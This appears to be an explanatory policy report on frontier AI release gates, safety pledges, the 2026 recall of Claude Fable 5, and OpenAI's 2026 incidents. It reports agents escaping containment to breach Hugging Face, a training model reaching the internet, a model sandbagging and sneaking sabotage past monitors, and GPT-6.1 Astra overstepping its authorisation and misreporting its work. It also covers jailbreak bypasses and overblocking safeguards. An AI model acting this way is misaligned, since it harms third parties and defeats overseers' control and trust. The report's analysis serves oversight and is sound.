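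The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute's panel included several people who share that concern. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which has a different purpose, reached a similar finding on audits. It said that outside assessment of whether developers follow their frameworks was still limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

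### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

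The rationale for such a clause is that a safeguard achieves less once the danger is available elsewhere. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from a competitor's chatbot, OpenAI's refusal to provide them inconveniences honest researchers and barely slows a criminal. This argument depends on the two systems being equally dangerous. A second unguarded model may be easier to use, reach more people or provide information the first one lacks, and OpenAI itself judges whether its model would add to the danger in these ways.

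Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who criticized the clause (Fortune, 2025). The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version of the policy in February 2026.

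Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Thresholds were much harder to measure than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have settled the question, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and one company might be unable to build the strongest protections alone. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

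Competition was the other reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argued that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

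Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy under which the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. The old policy was therefore less firm than Anthropic suggested when it described the policy as applying regardless of what other developers did. The 2026 rewrite expanded this exception.

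The new policy still promises delays in some circumstances. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. But if a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report and get approval from the board and the Trust.

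The critics' main argument is that a pledge is most needed when a careless competitor is close behind. A company with no rivals loses little by pausing and hardly needs to promise that it will. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Standards set relative to competitors can also slip. If each company stays only slightly safer than its least careful competitor, all of them can lower their safeguards together without any falling to the bottom.

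Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long halt in training, since a company that stopped for a year might well fall too far behind to influence anyone. It is much weaker against waiting a few weeks for an audit of a finished model, because the company could keep training the next one in the meantime.

Companies can also pause without a pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI later withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry credited the summer pauses to an open letter that senior figures at both companies had signed. The letter sought government help to build a way of slowing frontier AI if needed. But the pauses came after the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and a threshold is meant to stop a company before that happens.

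### Why cutting tests can pay

A simple hypothetical game shows how competition can lead two companies to test less than either would like. Each company either tests its model fully or cuts the tests short. The table gives Company A's payoff, and Company B faces the same choice.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 10 | 4 |
| A cuts testing | 14 | 7 |

If B tests fully, A gets 14 by cutting its tests and launching first, and 10 by testing fully. If B cuts its tests, A gets 7 by cutting too, and 4 by testing fully while B takes its customers. Cutting is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore cut their tests and get 7, although each would have got 10 if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

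If a regulator fines companies 5 units for cutting their tests, A's payoff from cutting falls from 14 to 9 if B tests, and from 7 to 2 if B cuts. Testing is now better for A either way, since it yields 10 if B tests and 4 if B cuts. Both companies therefore test, neither pays the fine, and both are better off than they were without it.

Any fine above 4 would have this effect if the regulator caught every company that cut testing. If it catches only half of them, the fine has to exceed 8. An auditor with access to test records makes detection more likely, which can make much of that increase unnecessary.

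The game also shows how a promise tied to rivals' behavior could help. Suppose the companies release models year after year, and each promises to test as long as the other does. A company that cuts its tests gets 14 once, but its rival then cuts its tests too, and both get 7 from then on. Over enough releases, testing gives each company a higher total. This works only if each company can tell whether the other is testing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information about competitors to know which of its conditional promises applies. Common audits could supply that information.

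The dilemma depends on the numbers chosen for the payoffs. If cutting tests exposed a company to large enough losses from accidents or lawsuits, full testing would be the better choice even without a fine. The table also leaves out harm to the public, so even an outcome that suits both companies may be bad for everyone else.

### What a month's wait costs

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into one index of AI capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median time a model stayed at the top of that index was seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up about 61 percent of that time if the developer's rivals didn't have to wait too.

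Suppose Company A finishes a model on 1 March and Company B finishes a better one on 19 April. Without a review, A has the best model on the market for 49 days. If only A waits 30 days, it launches on 31 March and leads for 19 days. If both wait 30 days, A launches on 31 March and B on 19 May, so A still leads for 49 days. A company therefore loses much less of its competitive position when its rivals must wait too, which is why it might refuse to wait alone yet support a law that makes everyone wait.

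A would still lose ground, though, to competitors the gate doesn't cover, such as a foreign developer outside the law's reach or a model whose weights anyone can download. A would also lose ground if its review took longer than B's. If the reviewer needs 60 days for A and only 20 for B, A's lead shrinks from 49 days to 9. Gottheimer's proposed limit of 60 days is longer than the median lead, so uneven reviews could eliminate a typical leader's entire lead.

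A regular 30-day review would delay every launch by a month, but it wouldn't make launches less frequent, because developers can build the next model while they wait. A lead on Epoch's index also differs from a commercial lead, because many customers don't change supplier whenever a new model ranks first, and the model that takes first place sometimes comes from the company that already held it.

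The short leads also weaken Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead. The promise applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and a company that expects to lead for about seven weeks will rarely have such evidence.

Revenue gives a rough upper limit on the sales a company could lose during a delay. Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters. At that rate, the company takes in about $5.3 billion in 30 days. If it held back one model for that long, it would lose only the extra sales the model would have brought in, because it would still be selling its existing ones. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, the delay would cost about $530 million in sales. The loss of profit would be smaller, since running models is expensive, and some customers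 would buy a month later. But a customer who signs a long contract with a competitor during the wait may be gone for years, so the eventual loss could be larger than the sales lost in that month.

These sums help show whether a fine would change a company's decision. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, or about 0.2 percent of the $530 million in the example. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be nearly $2 billion for a company of Anthropic's size. If that fine were the only cost of skipping a required check, waiting would make financial sense only if the company expected at least a 27 percent chance of paying it.

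### Buyers, insurers and courts

Some commercial pressures favour delaying a model's release until it has been audited. A bank or hospital that builds a service on a new model has to answer for the model's mistakes, so it may refuse to buy until it has seen an independent report. A few large customers could force audits this way without any new law. They are likely to ask about the risks they bear themselves, such as leaked records and wrong answers. A bank has little commercial reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to somebody making a weapon.

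Insurers could press for audits too. An insurer that covers a developer or its customers wants to know how likely a claim is, and can charge more or refuse cover if there has been no independent audit. This gives the developer a financial reason to pay for a thorough audit instead of a flattering one. But insurers price risks from past claims, and there are few on frontier AI. They may instead exclude AI risks from their policies, which would leave them no reason to demand an audit. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some corporate policies.

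Liability can replace the fine in the game. If cutting tests adds a 10 percent chance of an accident for which a court would make the developer pay 50 units, the expected cost is 5 units, and full testing becomes the better choice. This works only if the developer believes that victims could trace the harm to its model and prove that better testing would have prevented it, which may be hard when many companies sell similar systems.

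Fear of lawsuits can also discourage openness. Stelling and colleagues recognise that detailed safety commitments may expose a company to legal claims, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will". New York employers had a similar reason not to publish their bias audits. Liability is also limited by what a company and its insurers can pay. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay at most a tenth of it from its own assets, so liability deters the largest disasters least.

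## The recall and return of Claude Fable 5

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 left early government access to frontier models voluntary. Ten days later, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of which had been open to the public for three days. Both were back in use within three weeks. The department is not known to have published the standard it applied.

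### The order of 2 June

The order's section on frontier models is mainly about hacking. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to vetted organisations, not directly before a public launch. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

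Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this limits only that section. Another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department controls exports. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the tests and the voluntary framework. Anthropic launched its new models after one week, when there was no finished procedure to follow.

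### From launch to recall

Anthropic had shared its first Mythos model with a limited group in April, warning that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute widely. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking. A less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.

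Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards in the weeks before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic had said at launch that complete resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

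Researchers at Amazon then found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Under export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States.

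Members of Congress understood the directive to be an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. If so, the government imposed a licensing requirement on a frontier model ten days after the president signed an order that declined to create one.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access first (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5, so the more dangerous version returned before the one with more safeguards. That order makes sense if the government was worried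 about who could use the model, since Anthropic had vetted the Mythos users and anybody could sign up for Fable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back in service the next day.

### Two accounts of the dispute

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". By this account, officials had made clear that the release would be the first test case for the new order, and the company dismissed their concerns when the bypass became known. Officials thought Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more seriously.

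A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Bove relayed a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. These accounts are partly compatible, because Anthropic could have been willing to repair Fable 5 but unwilling to take it offline before seeing evidence. An official who thought the danger urgent might well have seen that as dismissing the problem.

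The two sides also disagreed about what the bypass had unlocked. Fox Business reported that it opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos, the more advanced model. Anthropic said the bypass exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It added that applying this standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That follows if any narrow bypass is grounds for a recall, because no developer can prevent them all. But Anthropic had inferred this standard, since the government had not stated one. A rule against only those bypasses that unlock the full abilities of Mythos would stop far fewer releases.

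### Which claims have independent support

Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic on the technical question. On 14 June, 54 security executives, practitioners and vendors published an open letter asking the government to lift the directive and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. Two days later, the letter had nearly 150 signatures. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, SC Media reported.

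Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 couldn't turn its findings into fully autonomous attacks, whereas the Mythos models could. This contradicts the claim that the bypass gave full access. Many of the signatories have an interest in the outcome because they use such models for defensive work or sell products to people who do. Still, the government has published no technical evidence against their position, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that by all accounts the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

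Other claims rest on Anthropic's word, mostly in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Anthropic's claim | Independent support |
|---|---|
| Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities | The open letter and CyberScoop broadly agree |
| Every other model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code | No published replication |
| Testers found no universal jailbreak | CyberScoop reported in June that outside research since launch had not found a way past the hacking safeguards |
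| The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases | None known |
| CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong" | CAISI is not known to have said so publicly |

News reports repeated the last two claims but cited Anthropic, so they aren't independent evidence. CyberScoop gave the blocking rate as 99.9 percent, a stronger figure than Anthropic's own. Lutnick publicly confirmed that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement supports the claim that the government was eventually satisfied, but not the 99 percent figure or the praise from CAISI.

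Even if the blocking rate is accurate, it applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and repeated attempts could still succeed. If the classifier stopped exactly 99 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring may catch the person first. The company also says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

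### What Anthropic agreed to

Neither side has published a full list of conditions for the models' return. The known changes come from Anthropic's announcement, which describes a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so some users lost help they had been getting safely. The launch safeguards had already frustrated many security workers. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research".

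Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. The partners will be able to test the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. The company will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing and set aside computing power for government research. These commitments are not legally binding and do not give the government a veto over a release.

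The directive was about foreign nationals, but none of the known changes deals with nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what Anthropic had done to keep foreign nationals out, and the company restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. This suggests that Commerce was really concerned about the safeguard and used export controls because they were the quickest legal way to stop the model. A law written for such cases could have addressed the safeguard directly, perhaps without cutting off every foreign employee and customer.

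### A scale for judging bypasses

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, SecurityBrief UK reported, and has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools offer.
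- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
- Ease of weaponisation: how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

Amazon's bypass would score low on capability gain if weaker models could do the same work. It would also score low on breadth if, as Anthropic says, it unlocked only routine defensive tasks. Officials who believed it unlocked the model's full cyber abilities would score it high on both. With the scale, both sides would have known which tests to run, though it wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

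A shared scale also needs a scorer and a rule for what each score triggers. The developer has an interest in a low score, and a rival that reports a flaw may have an interest in a high one. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks. It promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for such a jailbreak as soon as it confirms the severity. A government would probably want to act before the damage, so it would need its own threshold for suspending a model.

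### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June.

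Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers needed government clearance, which consisted of OpenAI sharing names and officials giving feedback. OpenAI said only, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Sharing a list is a much weaker requirement than getting approval for every name on it, and no published rule defined which applied.

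OpenAI described the step as short-term and objected to it as a "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders. The company had found that Sol, the most capable version, did not reach the Critical cyber level in OpenAI's own safety framework, so the government was asking for more caution than OpenAI's rules required. OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But two weeks earlier Anthropic had lost its best models within hours of a dispute with the same government, and OpenAI almost certainly understood that refusing carried a similar risk. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had already described the government's approach as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

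### What a standing gate could have added

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the recall (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other available models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade officials to lift the controls, and who would decide. A well-written gating law would make most of those answers public before a model launched.

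Suppose Congress had let an agency suspend a model immediately if a bypass gave attackers help they couldn't get from other available models. The agency would have two days to show the developer its evidence. The suspension would end after ten days unless the agency renewed it with written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a technical panel. Anthropic could then have tested Amazon's finding on weaker models and submitted the results. If the panel had agreed that the weaker models were just as helpful, Fable 5 would have been back before the end of June. If the bypass had unlocked Mythos's abilities, the panel could have kept Fable 5 offline on evidence that someone outside the dispute had examined.

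The actual recall had none of these protections, as far as is publicly known. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. The restrictions had no announced end date and lasted 18 days, more than a third of the seven weeks that the median leading model spends at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that an informal system without published criteria or an appeal process lets the government favour some companies over others. In this case, Anthropic had been in a public feud with the Pentagon for months. There is no evidence that the feud caused the directive, but outsiders can't rule it out without published reasons.

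Officials have a reasonable case for acting before explaining their decision. If they believed that anyone with an account could use Fable 5 to attack hospitals or banks, waiting for a hearing would have been irresponsible. Publishing the details could have taught attackers the technique. These are good reasons for an emergency power and for keeping some evidence confidential, but the government could still have shown that evidence to Anthropic and set a date to review the decision.

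### A tested model, recalled anyway

The case suggests that a completed check does not settle whether a model is safe enough. According to Anthropic, the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet had the model withdrawn three days after launch. A rule requiring only that outsiders finish testing before release would have allowed Fable 5's release on 9 June.

The testers' main reported result was that they found no universal jailbreak, and Amazon's narrow bypass doesn't contradict that. Nobody had publicly set a limit beforehand on how many narrow bypasses a model could have, or how serious they could be, and still be released. The tests could therefore go well and still leave open the question the government later acted on. More weeks of testing might have uncovered Amazon's technique, but the testers would still have had to decide whether it mattered.

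The check was also an evaluation, not a full audit. An audit might have examined whether Anthropic had a good plan for handling a bypass after launch, including whom to call and when to take the model offline. That could have helped more than further test attacks on the safeguards, since the two sides disagreed about the response as well as the flaw.

No test before launch can find every bypass, because a public model attracts far more people trying to break it than any auditor could hire. A gate therefore also needs a recall procedure for flaws found after launch. Commerce could recall Fable 5, and Anthropic could repair it, only because the company had not published the model's weights.

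## OpenAI's testing breach and the model it withheld in 2026

In July 2026, after Fable 5's return, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, so neither a check before release nor a power of recall would have prevented the break-in. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, despite placing it at the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. Later that month it withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model overstepped its instructions and misreported its work.

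### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran several of its models with reduced safeguards to measure how well they could attack computer systems. The agents, copies of the models working on tasks on their own, were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment. According to OpenAI, they instead communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

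OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and that OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype.

On 27 June, weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. Staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The tool had detected the isolation failure, but staff misjudged what the alert meant.

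OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. It also concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain very capable models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour separately. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

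The outside review had limits. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only in mid-August, after the reviewers had pointed out gaps. Redwood Research believed that redactions removed important information from the published version. The reviewers also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general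 goal.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company can release a model rated Critical if it judges its safeguards good enough. For Astra, the safeguards had to address both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had requested.

There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. It scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

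The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI has separate filters for requests the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's figure as 48 percent for what appears to be the same test.

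UK AISI's results were less reassuring. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The two sets of results rank the models in opposite order, but both may be right because the tests differed.

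OpenAI itself disclosed another weakness on release day. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than Sol's. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors.

The decision was up to OpenAI's leaders, but the company's two safety statements for the launch do not name anyone who signed off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Neither group is known to have had a vote in the decision.

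On 3 September, OpenAI released a restricted version. It went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber features, and OpenAI planned to widen that group later through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems would also lose some help.

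### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, as early as October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. On 28 September the company announced that it would not. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done.

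*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's fuller account. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said that reducing laziness involves a trade-off, because a model that gives up at every obstacle is not much use, but one that always finds a way around may do things it shouldn't. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models.

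The rule behind this decision is harder to identify than the one behind Astra's release. OpenAI publishes definitions of High and Critical capability, but Jain referred only to an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". The evidence came from internal tests, after which researchers raised concerns and OpenAI itself decided to withhold the model. The company is not known to have published the test scores or the limit the model missed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the available information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

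Users kept access to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI upgraded the lighter Sol model to version 6.1 at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Some reports described GPT-6.1 Astra as scrapped, while the Associated Press called it delayed (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI cancelled that version but hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base. As of early December, GPT-6.1 Astra is not known to have been released.

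OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. The model reached Critical for cyber risk and was the first OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning that it could contribute substantially to building better AI. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened the model's default cyber restrictions, which left it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

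### How the training pauses ended

OpenAI also paused training twice. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped some frontier training for two weeks and held back its larger runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models.

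OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. It had first had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several more weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

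There is no general halt. In late November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), but neither company had committed to stopping.

### Why a gate at public release can be too late

The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence that a gate at public release misses some of the periods when a model is most dangerous. An auditor assigned to check OpenAI's next product would have had no reason to examine the prototype. The September escape happened in training, when there was no finished model to audit. A company can also keep a model in-house indefinitely and use it for research, so blocking its release wouldn't end the risk. Anthropic made the same point to Axios.

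More testing before release could add to the danger, because testers often have to weaken a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, as OpenAI did in July. A law that requires thorough tests of hacking ability will lead to more of these experiments, so it should also set rules for containing them.

Existing duties provide limited coverage of this period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with California and EU law, applies its risk process to externally deployed models but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

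A release gate is still useful because release gives the model to people who may want to misuse it. If OpenAI is right that its production safeguards would have stopped the July attack, some models are safer after release than in the laboratory. That would strengthen the case for adding an earlier checkpoint, because the public would learn little about safety in the laboratory from an audit of the product.

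### Proposals for earlier checkpoints

The licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* would require a regulator's permission before large training runs. Companies have also promised their own checks. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi noted that an early version of OpenAI's framework set one threshold for deployment and another for further training.

On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety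 cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to developing a system as well as deploying it.

A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet. To support this, the developer would describe the barriers, report the results of attempts to break them, and explain what would happen if they failed. A reviewer could challenge each part separately. OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence on alignment, containment and monitoring, written dissents, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for tamper-proof records and a monitor that can pause a run automatically.

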